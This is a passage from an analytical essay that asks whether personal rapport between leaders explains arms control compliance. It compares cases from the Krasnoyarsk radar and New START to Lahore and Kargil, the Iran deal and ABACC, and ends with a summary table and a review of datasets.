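The two sides then argued over what Moscow would get for removing the radar. Moscow first wanted the United States to scrap its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Soviet officials preparing for a summit also considered, as a last resort, offering to dismantle the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. In July 1988 Moscow publicly made a very similar offer, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. Viktor Karpov, the official who announced it, still denied that the radar was a violation. The Americans had relied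 on his word in SALT II, but a negotiator who keeps his own promises can still defend a false position when his government tells him to.

Washington refused the offer, which would have restricted Reagan's missile defence programme in return for ending a violation. A review of the ABM Treaty broke up in Geneva that August. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported an American statement that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood. The United States also threatened to declare a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty. Moscow then handed the site to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", because the Americans wanted Moscow to admit the violation as well as demolish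 the radar.

In September 1989, Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that in October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty. Demolition began in May 1990, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) described it as an attempt to clear the way for a treaty on strategic arms.

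Satellite evidence made the charge credible, but it hardly changed between 1983 and 1989, so it cannot explain why Moscow gave way when it did. Asia Times credits Western firmness, which surely made the radar harder to keep, but for years Moscow responded only with counter-demands. Firmness worked once Moscow had a leader who wanted a strategic arms treaty and was willing to blame past policy. Shevardnadze presented the admission as proof of a new habit of correcting mistakes.

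Personal relations probably mattered less. Moscow had offered to dismantle the radar, with conditions, in July 1988, before James Baker became Bush's secretary of state, so Baker's friendship with Shevardnadze cannot explain that decision. It might help to explain why Moscow later dropped its conditions, since the two men held unusually relaxed talks in Wyoming in the same month as Gorbachev's letter.

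### New START

Rose Gottemoeller, an assistant secretary of state, and Anatoly Antonov, a department head at the Russian Foreign Ministry, led the New START negotiations in 2009 and 2010. Their delegations argued for months about inspections, telemetry and an American proposal to give every missile a serial number. The Russians resented the proposal because it seemed to assume that they would cheat. By one American official's account, they also kept asking why anyone needed inspectors now that relations had improved.

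Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, settled much of this themselves when they met in Copenhagen in December 2009. Medvedev agreed to serial numbers provided both sides used them. Obama got 18 inspections a year instead of the 10 Moscow had proposed, and in return accepted telemetry from only five launches a year. The Americans could not get their resident inspectors back into the Votkinsk missile plant, but Russia agreed instead to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory.

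Alecsandru attributes these compromises to trust that the presidents built in secret talks about missile defence and Iran. An ordinary trade explains them about as well, since each side gave up something it wanted less for something it wanted more. When Medvedev asked for limits on missile defence in February 2010, Obama threatened to abandon the treaty, and Medvedev eventually gave way. Alecsandru acknowledges that little information exists about why he did. Her account is also hard to test, because she treats some of the compromises as evidence of the trust that she uses to explain them.

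Her study of the 2002 Moscow Treaty fits poorly with the idea that trust brings closer inspection. She finds that trust in Putin helped persuade George W. Bush to sign a legally binding treaty, which he had not wanted. The treaty had no verification provisions, and the two countries kept using the inspections under START.

Under New START, which came into force in February 2011, the hosts at a missile base declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted. They could do this ten times a year. If 10% of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only 2% did, the chance would have been about 18%. The successor in the earlier example, who complies only if the chance of detection is above 37.5%, would therefore have avoided cheating on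 a large scale but might have risked it on a few missiles.

The routine worked for nine years. Each side made its full 18 inspections in 2011, and the two governments exchanged more than 2,300 notifications that year about the movement and status of their weapons, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Inspectors had made 328 visits by March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted them, and the total number of notifications had passed 25,000 by early 2023. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year, discussed problems as they came up but did not solve all of them. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had disabled some converted submarine launch tubes and bombers. Inspections continued while that complaint remained open.

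The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections because of COVID-19. When Washington tried to restart them in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia said that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, says that the inspectors had visas, aircraft and open flight routes, and that there is no public evidence that the United States turned any away. A commission handles practical questions like this, but Russia would not meet. In January 2023 the State Department accused Russia of violating New START, the first such charge in the treaty's history, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

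Putin announced in February that Russia was suspending the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* lists his conditions for returning: the United States had to stop supporting Ukraine, and France and Britain had to join the arms control talks. Neither condition concerned how the inspections worked. Washington proposed an emergency session of the commission in March, and Moscow promptly refused. Antonov, who had negotiated the treaty and knew the Americans well, was the Russian ambassador in Washington throughout the breakdown, but his presence had no visible effect on it.

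Russia still promised to stay within New START's numerical limits, but its compliance was hard to verify. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly at times. The department admitted that inspections would not have removed all doubt. In December 2024 Russian officials repeated their promise but declined to discuss the American concerns or provide any information about them. The United States had also stopped sending its own data and notifications, so each side was relying increasingly on satellites and other intelligence.

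In September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States observe New START's limits for another year after it expired, without verification. Donald Trump said that it sounded like a good idea but, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*, apparently never answered before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In January, according to NTI's *The End of New START*, he told an interviewer that if the treaty expired, the United States would "just do a better agreement". *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

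The talks did not follow. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source who said there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday", since they would need long, meticulous work by experts, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

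In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits, though Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. Their officials had no text to negotiate and no commission to meet in.

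### Trust without a relationship

Simon and Simon think a communication channel can provide trust when the people using it have none. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline, a direct link for written messages, in 1963. By the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic communications were as fast, yet leaders kept using the hotline. Simon and Simon argue that a leader who uses it invites the other to act as if the two trusted each other during a crisis. They expect this to work when both leaders see the situation as a crisis, keep the messages private and write to each other directly.

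During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 hotline messages in six days. They had little relationship to build on, since American aircraft had bombed North Vietnam while Kosygin was visiting the country in 1965. When Egypt claimed that American forces were fighting alongside Israel, Kosygin told the Egyptian ambassador that Johnson had given his personal assurance that this was untrue, and that Soviet intelligence had seen nothing unusual. Kosygin rejected Egypt's claim after checking Johnson's assurance against other evidence, much as a consultative commission would.

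Trouble began when events contradicted the leaders' messages. Johnson promised to restrain Israel, but the fighting continued, and on 10 June 1967 Kosygin used the hotline to threaten action that could lead to a clash. When war broke out in October 1973, Nixon and Brezhnev trusted each other much more than Johnson and Kosygin had. They exchanged 30 messages that month, eight of them by hotline. Again Israel kept fighting after a ceasefire, and Brezhnev began to doubt Nixon's honesty. Nixon made matters worse by describing one of Brezhnev's letters at a press conference.

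Simon and Simon had few Soviet documents and chose two crises that ended peacefully. They accept that real trust and acting as if one trusts look the same from outside. Fear of nuclear war could have produced the same careful messages. Their cases are more convincing as evidence of how trust fails. In both wars, the dispute was over the conduct of an ally that neither leader fully controlled, and sincere promises about that ally's behaviour soon stopped being believable.

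Inspectors have to rely on equipment and access that the other side could manipulate. In 2007 Britain and Norway began studying how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons might confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons the inspectors. They also developed an information barrier, a device that measures radiation from a sealed container and shows only a pass or fail result.

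Hosts worry that such a device might leak secrets, and inspectors worry that the hosts might have rigged it to pass anything. Building it together reduces both fears, as does letting the inspectors choose one of several identical copies for the measurement and take another away to examine. This creates confidence in the procedure, which a new team can inherit when the original inspectors leave. But Britain and Norway are allies, and their exercise involved no real warhead or violation. It could test whether the procedures were workable, but it could show little about whether Russian and American inspectors would come to trust each other, or whether inspectors who liked their hosts would check less carefully.

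### Whether attachment to a treaty hides violations

People who have worked hard for an agreement may not want to discover that the other side is breaking it. Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official in the first Trump administration, makes this criticism in *Showing “Tough Love” in Demythologizing Arms Control* (2025), saying that Western governments sometimes want arms control so much that they undermine their own efforts. Russia began testing its banned INF missile in 2008, and Washington knew soon afterwards but did not announce a violation until 2014. Britain, France and Germany took even longer to agree, and Ford thinks they feared that doing so would end the treaty. He adds that more than a decade passed between the first American assessment that Iran had an early nuclear weapons programme and an official statement that it had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

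Proponents of the managerial view of compliance can reply that early accusations can be wrong, as a public accusation in 1973 about the Soviet silos would have been. Governments also need time to gather proof and protect its sources, and a state finds it easier to stop a violation quietly than to confess to it. A quick challenge also does not guarantee a remedy. The Reagan administration, which had little enthusiasm for the ABM Treaty, challenged the Krasnoyarsk radar at once, but the radar was still standing when Reagan left office.

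The Biden administration's conduct also counts against Ford's argument. It extended New START within weeks of taking office, yet formally accused Russia of noncompliance within about six months of Russia's refusal to readmit inspectors. Ford could fairly answer that nobody can overlook an open refusal, and that hope distorts judgement mainly when the evidence is secret and incomplete, as it was with the INF missile. But that answer doesn't explain well what happened after 2014, when Washington had stated its finding and, by Ford's account, did little except talk while Russia prepared to deploy the missile.

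But his examples do not show that personal trust causes the delay. Obama had little trust in Putin by 2014, and the European governments that hesitated were protecting a treaty rather than a personal relationship with Russian leaders. Officials can be slow to act on a violation because they value an agreement, even when they distrust everyone on the other side.

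## When trust between leaders does and does not reach the state

Commissions and inspectors can settle a dispute only if the people who control the weapons want to settle it. Some of those people may never have shared the leaders' trust in each other, and an army chief or a legislature can then wreck the agreement while both leaders are still in office. Yarhi-Milo raised this aggregation problem in a review of Wheeler's book. Turnover is a separate problem because a successor has usually neither met the other leader nor promised them anything, and may have won office by attacking the agreement.

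Turnover among leaders matters more the longer an agreement has to last, and small differences in how the agreement looks to new leaders add up over decades. If each new leader on either side had a 90% chance of keeping it, the agreement would have about a 48% chance of surviving seven changes of leader. If each had a 98% chance, that figure would be about 87%.

### Lahore and Kargil

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. *I Had Gone to Lahore With a Message of Goodwill* (Wheeler, 2010) examines the dramatic gesture, or "leap of trust", that Vajpayee then made. After a friendly lunch in New York that September, Vajpayee and Sharif often talked by telephone. In February 1999 Sharif told an Indian editor that he would welcome Vajpayee on the first bus to run between Delhi and Lahore in 51 years. Vajpayee accepted within a day.

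In Lahore, Indian Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee visited the Minar-e-Pakistan, a monument to the 1940 demand for a separate Muslim state. None of his predecessors had gone there, and many Pakistanis took their absence as a sign that India had never accepted their country's existence.

Officials had failed for months to agree on nuclear confidence measures, mainly because Pakistan wanted progress on Kashmir first. Vajpayee and Sharif broke the deadlock in a day and a half. In a memorandum, the two governments promised to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, to keep their moratoriums on nuclear tests except in an emergency, and to improve their communications. They planned to turn these promises into a treaty by the middle of the year. The memorandum did not limit weapons or provide for inspections. To get the agreement, Sharif accepted vague wording on Kashmir, although his army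 had pressed him not to compromise.

In early May, India discovered that Pakistani soldiers and irregular fighters had occupied high ground near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. The fighting raised fears of nuclear war and ended only after American intervention. Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, led the group behind the operation. Wheeler, writing in Jervis and colleagues, calls him a veto player, someone who can block what the leader has agreed.

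Three witnesses disagree about what Sharif knew, and all of them had reason to shift the blame. Musharraf wrote that he had briefed Sharif twice in the three weeks before the summit and again in March. Niaz Naik, a Pakistani mediator, said Sharif knew nothing until late April. Shamshad Ahmad, then the foreign secretary, says in Kashmir Times' *Trump's Boast Rekindles Kargil's Buried Secret* that neither he nor Sharif knew when the infiltration began, and that Sharif looked shocked at a full briefing on 17 May.

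Wheeler thinks Sharif probably approved an operation without knowing how large it was. If so, Vajpayee may have misjudged Sharif's intentions as well as overestimated his power. Sharif may have wanted peace and also thought a small military advance was compatible with it. Vajpayee could hardly have detected that at Lahore, because Sharif would not have felt that he was lying.

The good relations may also have made India less watchful. After the summit, India cut back surveillance flights near the dividing line and played down reports of Pakistani activity. But both armies usually left their highest posts in winter, so the intruders might have escaped notice anyway. The Pakistani army had reportedly begun preparing the operation before the summit, so the summit did not prompt it.

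During the fighting, an Indian official regretted that India had offered nothing on Kashmir, which left Sharif with nothing to show a sceptical army. Such an offer probably would not have persuaded Musharraf, who by Wheeler's account did not want a negotiated settlement that stopped Pakistan from taking Kashmir. Helping a counterpart persuade his own sceptics is still sensible in general.

Musharraf overthrew Sharif in October 1999. He and Vajpayee met at Agra in 2001 but could not agree even on a joint declaration. Yet in 2005, with Musharraf in power and Vajpayee out of office, the two countries signed an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. They signed another on nuclear accidents in 2007 (Mehmood 2024, *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*). Musharraf had wrecked the Lahore process, but his government adopted some of its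 measures, presumably because they were useful to both armies and demanded little of them.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and soon afterwards began a large expansion of its secret programme, much of it under civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

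In 1988 Soviet doctors went to the United States to explain the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading opponent of germ weapons, found their account plausible. In 1992 he took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military plant. Some of the doctors may have believed the official story, which would have made them more convincing.

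The Soviet biological weapons programme continued while Reagan and Gorbachev were negotiating the INF Treaty. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Thatcher and Bush each raised it privately with Gorbachev in 1990, but he did not admit to it. A Politburo colleague had sent him a memorandum about the programme that May, so by then he had been told something about it. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1992.

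Gorbachev let American officers into his missile bases but did not disclose the Soviet biological weapons program. Trust in him on missiles was therefore a poor guide to his government's conduct on biological weapons. The lack of inspections at biological sites made cheating easier, although inspectors would have had a harder job there than at a missile base, because a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. In 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to visit each other's biological sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years.

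### Singapore and Hanoi

Before Trump and Kim met in Singapore in June 2018, Wheeler asked in *Trust in Face-to-Face Diplomacy* whether Kim's successors would honour a promise to give up his long-range missiles, and how Kim could rely on a president who was considering leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Five weeks before the summit, Trump announced that he was leaving the deal.

In Singapore, Trump spoke of a "very special bond" with Kim and suspended the large annual military exercises with South Korea. He did so without consulting South Korea, Japan or even the Pentagon. Kim refrained from nuclear and long-range missile tests. Each step addressed one of the other side's fears. But the American military carried out a weaker version of Trump's gesture. It kept holding smaller exercises with South Korean forces, and North Korea took this as bad faith, according to Wheeler's reply in Jervis and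 colleagues.

The Hanoi summit in February 2019 failed because the leaders themselves disagreed, not because officials resisted. Kim wanted broad sanctions relief in return for closing his main nuclear complex, and Trump thought the offer too small.

When North Korea fired short-range missiles that May, Trump said he did not consider it a breach of trust "at all". A trusted counterpart might hope for such leniency. Trump's reading was defensible because Kim had not promised to stop testing short-range missiles, but the tests gave North Korean engineers useful data. Trump may also have wanted to protect a diplomatic success he had advertised at home. The summits produced no agreed limits or inspections, so they offer some evidence about reaching an agreement but almost none about compliance.

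### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept wide-ranging inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Early that year, with the talks stalled, Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, took a larger role and began working with Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Harvard Gazette's *Faith still strong in Iran nuclear deal* (2016) reports that both men had ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that their scientific background helped them see what each side needed.

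The United States wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, a period known as the "breakout time". Breakout time depends on the number and type of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stockpile and how far Iran has already enriched it. People who understood the physics could accept a looser limit on one of these in exchange for a tighter limit on another. Moniz told The World in *Of course two MIT alums got the ball rolling* (2015) that he and Salehi had resolved some of the technical issues.

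Moniz later told the podcast Decouple that personal trust had helped make the negotiation possible. He added that the inspection and transparency provisions were even more important than the limits on Iran's technology. He evidently valued rapport for reaching the agreement but relied on those provisions to make sure Iran kept it.

The trust did not extend far beyond the negotiators. During the talks, Time reported that hardliners in Tehran distrusted their own delegation and the delegates were unsure whether Iran's rulers would approve a deal. In Washington, majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the agreement but could not block it. Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty.

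The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN nuclear inspectorate, repeatedly verified that Iran was observing the deal's main limits. Twice in 2016 Iran slightly exceeded its 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and then sent the excess abroad. Trump still left the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, objecting that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. A ratified treaty might have been harder to leave, but less than a year later he gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

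Turnover in Washington explains the American withdrawal, but not Iran's response. Salehi and Zarif were still in office in July 2019, when Iran began to exceed the limits on its stockpile and enrichment. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, not far below the 90% typical of weapons. Iran argued that the deal allowed it to reduce its commitments if the other side broke its own. Trump had already removed most of the benefits Iran would have lost by violating the deal, and the Iran
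negotiators' experience of working with Moniz and Kerry did not make up for that loss.

Several of Obama's negotiators returned to government under Joe Biden in January 2021 and tried to revive the deal. Salehi and Zarif stayed in their posts until that August, after Iran had elected a new president. For about seven months, people who had negotiated the deal held office on both sides, but they did not restore it.

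In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites during a new round of talks between Washington and Tehran, and the United States joined the attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that American coercion and Iranian confrontation had been eroding trust throughout those negotiations. A second war began on 28 February 2026. A speaker in WBUR's *Inside the breakdown of U.S.-Iran nuclear talks* (2026) thought it possible that Trump had used the preceding talks to gain time to prepare an attack. Whether or not he did, Iranian officials now have reason to suspect that an offer to negotiate is cover for military preparations.

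By November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. A confidential IAEA report discussed another plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the year before but had not let anyone inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

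Iran may be hiding violations. It may also fear that its enemies would learn from inspectors' reports what survived the bombing. This is an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security, and outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone which motive is stronger. Moniz, quoted in EFI Foundation's *Moniz Joins CNBC to Discuss Efforts for a New Iran Deal*, considered conditions "far less favorable" than a decade earlier.

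### Egypt and Israel

Sadat and Begin did not like or trust each other much when they reached the 1979 treaty between Egypt and Israel. Stein argues in Jervis and colleagues that the treaty came from a "flinty-eyed calculus of risk" after two years of hard bargaining. Confidence between the two governments grew over the following decades, and by the time Stein wrote, their leaders were actively cooperating on security.

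An assassin killed Sadat in 1981, and Begin resigned in 1983. The treaty's hardest test came in 2012, when Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi, a member of the Muslim Brotherhood, which had long opposed it. He kept the treaty during his year in office.

The treaty between Egypt and Israel is mainly a peace treaty, but it includes arms control. Egypt regained the Sinai peninsula and accepted limits on its forces there. In the zone nearest the Suez Canal, it may keep one mechanised division with up to 22,000 people and 230 tanks. International observers check these limits, and large-scale cheating would be hard to hide in open desert. When Egypt has wanted extra troops to fight militants in Sinai, it has often obtained Israel's consent. The United States has also given both countries large amounts of military aid, which a return to war would put at risk.

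Few arms control agreements come with so many reasons to comply. There was also some personal trust in the negotiations, since Sadat was close to Jimmy Carter, who mediated between him and Begin for 13 days at Camp David. Stein's case is good evidence that the two principals need not trust each other, but it doesn't show whether they could have managed without someone whom at least one of them trusted.

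### The exchange of nuclear lists

India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and each 1 January they exchange lists of the sites' locations. This agreement is also a confidence-building measure, because it doesn't limit any weapons.

The agreement grew out of fear of attacks on nuclear facilities. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan received reports that India was planning a similar raid. At a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart, Raja Ramanna, in person that Pakistan would respond to a raid by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai.

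In December 1985 Rajiv Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, and Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's president, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Officials needed three rounds of talks to turn the promise into a written agreement. Mehmood writes that Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts but dropped it because India feared it would lead to inspections.

Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, think that relationships between the leaders helped the agreement succeed and last. They recall that in January 1988 Gandhi suddenly flew to Peshawar to offer condolences after the death of Abdul Ghaffar Khan, a Pashtun leader whom many Indians revered, and that Zia cleared his plane to land. Such gestures may well have made the agreement easier to reach.

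They do not explain its survival nearly as well. Zia died in August 1988, before the two countries signed. Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, who were prime ministers at the signing that December, both lost office before the agreement took effect in January 1991. Other leaders exchanged the first lists a year later. The exchanges continued after Kargil and after four days of fighting in May 2025. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counted the exchange on 1 January 2026 as the 35th in a row.

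The two governments give up very little by complying. Mehmood calculates from the 1999 lists, the only public ones, that the coordinates locate a site only to within a radius of 3 to 6 kilometres. A 6-kilometre radius covers about 113 square kilometres, which makes the list nearly useless for aiming a missile. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) considers it almost certain that neither side declares its nuclear weapons storage sites.

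Mehmood argues that an incomplete list does not violate the agreement, because each country may choose which sites to declare. That reading is generous, because the text requires each country to report "its nuclear installations and facilities" and defines them to include any installation with nuclear material. Both countries may have been breaking this rule for decades, with neither wanting to complain.

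The agreement has not made them trust each other much, either. Early on the morning of 28 May 1998, shortly before its own nuclear tests, Pakistan summoned the Indian high commissioner to warn against an attack on its nuclear sites. By then the two governments had exchanged lists seven times. Neither country has ever attacked the other's nuclear sites, but fear of retaliation could explain that without any agreement. Mehmood argues that the agreement still has practical value because, for example, it makes a commander less likely to hit a reactor by mistake, and it let both countries spend less on air defences around their sites.

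### How Argentina and Brazil built an inspectorate

Argentina and Brazil spent the 1970s competing for prestige while both developed nuclear technology outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Today each lets the other's inspectors into its nuclear plants. The inspectors work for the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* gives some of the credit for nuclear cooperation between Argentina and Brazil to the warm relationship between Raúl Alfonsín, who became Argentina's president in 1983, and José Sarney, who became Brazil's in 1985. At Iguazú in November 1985, they committed both countries to using nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. They later took each other to see sensitive facilities. In 1987, before announcing publicly that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium, Sarney told Alfonsín. Even officials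 who have never met the other president can use such visits and early warnings as evidence.

But cooperation had begun before the two men took office. Dunlap (2021), in *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, finds that nuclear officials made significant progress towards working together during a decade that most historians regard as acrimonious. In 1980 the countries' military rulers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, which led to informal meetings of experts. ABACC dates the start of trust between the countries to that agreement.

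The trust between Presidents Alfonsín of Argentina and Sarney of Brazil also did not extend to the whole Brazilian state. Brazil's armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme alongside the civilian one and had dug deep shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon, that looked suitable for a nuclear test. The presidents' friendship did not end any of this. Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor de Mello, took action in 1990. According to the Wilson Center, he sealed one of the shafts, renounced nuclear explosions in a speech at the United Nations, and appointed a head of the nuclear energy commission who helped dismantle the secret programme.

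That November, Collor and the new Argentine president, Carlos Menem, announced a common nuclear policy. In 1991 they signed the agreement that created ABACC. According to ABACC, both congresses approved it and it came into force in December. Collor and Menem, who built the inspectorate, had not formed the friendship between their predecessors, but they could continue the programme of visits and declarations that had come out of it.

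Brazilian and Argentine inspectors check each other's nuclear plants, and the IAEA carries out its own inspections in both countries. A new inspector can rely on the records and seals without knowing anyone on the other side. The system has not ended all secrecy. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges fully, saying it had to protect its technology, and Brazil and the agency eventually compromised.

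It is hard to say how much the friendship contributed. *How interpersonal communication leads to the development of trust between state leaders*, a master's thesis (Van der Hoeven, 2022), analysed documents from three decades of contacts. It makes only "careful claims" that openness and frequent interaction helped, partly because written records are an uncertain guide to what people think. Other changes also favoured cooperation. The countries had settled a serious quarrel over dams on the Paraná river in 1979, and their civilian presidents had their own reasons to bring military nuclear work under control. The friendship probably sped up a process already under way, and turned private reassurance into visits that the presidents' successors could expand.

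### The cases compared

The agreements below impose different obligations on states. Peace treaties and confidence measures are marked because compliance with them is weaker evidence about disarmament.

| Agreement | Rapport | Verification | Domestic support | Turnover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Strong by the time of signing | Intrusive until 2001 | Sceptics in both governments; large majority in the US Senate | Both signers gone by the end of 1991 | Missiles destroyed; later Russian violation; ended in 2019 |
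| New START, 2010 | Good between Obama and Medvedev | Up to 18 inspections a year, until 2020 | Senate approval over substantial opposition | New presidents in Russia (2012) and the United States (2017) | Limits met in 2018; expired in 2026 |
| Lahore memorandum, 1999 (confidence measure) | Warm | None | Opposition from Pakistan's army | Coup in Pakistan within eight months | Kargil fighting; some measures adopted later |
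| Singapore statement, 2018 (declaration of aims) | Warm in public | None | Doubts among Trump's advisers | None before Hanoi | No deal on weapons |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Good between negotiators | Intrusive | Opposition from Congress and Iranian hardliners | New US president in 2017 | Iranian compliance; US withdrawal in 2018; Iranian breaches from 2019 |
| Egypt–Israel treaty, 1979 (peace treaty) | Poor | International observers | Strong in Israel's parliament; contested in Egypt | Both signers gone by 1983 | Still in force |
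| India–Pakistan lists, 1988 (confidence measure) | Friendly at the start | None | Little serious opposition | Both prime ministers gone before it took effect | 35 yearly exchanges |
| ABACC agreement, 1991 | Warm between Alfonsín and Sarney | Inspections by the neighbour and the IAEA | Approval by both congresses | Successors made the agreement | Still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 (Soviet conduct only) | Closest under Gorbachev | None | Military and scientific establishment committed to the programme | Several Soviet leaders | Secret violation, admitted in 1992 |

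Rapport is a poor predictor of which of these agreements lasted. Verification is a somewhat better one, but the India–Pakistan lists have survived without any, and the Iran deal had intrusive inspections and still did not last. Nobody with the power to end the agreements still in force has stood to gain much by doing so. This explanation for their survival is hard to test, because outsiders infer what a government stood to gain partly from what it did, and so can fit the explanation to nearly any outcome afterwards.

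The nine cases are also weaker evidence than they appear. Rapport, verification, domestic support and turnover can each be present or absent, which gives 16 possible combinations, so at least seven are missing. The cases are not independent, because Trump's decisions affected four of them, Gorbachev appears in two, and India and Pakistan account for another two. The obligations also vary widely, from posting a list to destroying a whole class of missiles.

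A single case can disprove a claim that something always happens, so Lahore is enough to show that warmth between leaders does not always control an army. But scholars picked most of these cases because the leaders' relationship, or the way the agreement ended, was dramatic. They rarely write books about leaders who got on tolerably well and kept a dull agreement, and leaving those leaders out could make personal trust look either more or less useful than it usually is.

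## What statistics show about leaders and treaty compliance

A large sample that included routine agreements would correct much of this bias. However, no dataset appears to combine a measure of how well negotiators got on with a record of whether their governments later complied. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre has built a database of arms control agreements since 1817. The centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists files on the agreements, the weapons and facilities they cover, their compliance mechanisms and the links between them, but none on the people who negotiated them.

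Researchers have instead counted leaders' meetings, compared leaders' backgrounds, and studied what happens to commitments when leaders leave office.

### Meetings and backgrounds

Moyer, Meisel and colleagues (2025) introduced the first global dataset of leaders' foreign visits in *When heads of government and state (HOGS) fly*. According to the University of Denver, it covers more than 500 foreign trips by US presidents since 1990 and more than 6,000 visits by foreign leaders to the United States, from state dinners to trips for the UN General Assembly. These figures measure contact, which can occur without rapport. Druckman and Wallensteen (2017) write in *Summit Meetings* that Begin and Sadat disliked each other more after meeting at Camp David, so Carter had to deal with them separately.

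Druckman and Wallensteen listed all 103 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014, and compared them with the wars each country was fighting before, during and after the year of the meeting. They concluded that conflicts led to summits, but that the summits did not help manage the conflicts. They left trust out because they saw no easy way to measure it from records of events. They counted a ten-minute conversation between Obama and Putin the same as the three-day Tehran conference of 1943. The busiest year was 2010, when Obama and Medvedev met eight times. One of those meetings was the signing of New START, so the number of meetings may help explain the treaty's progress but is also partly a result of it.

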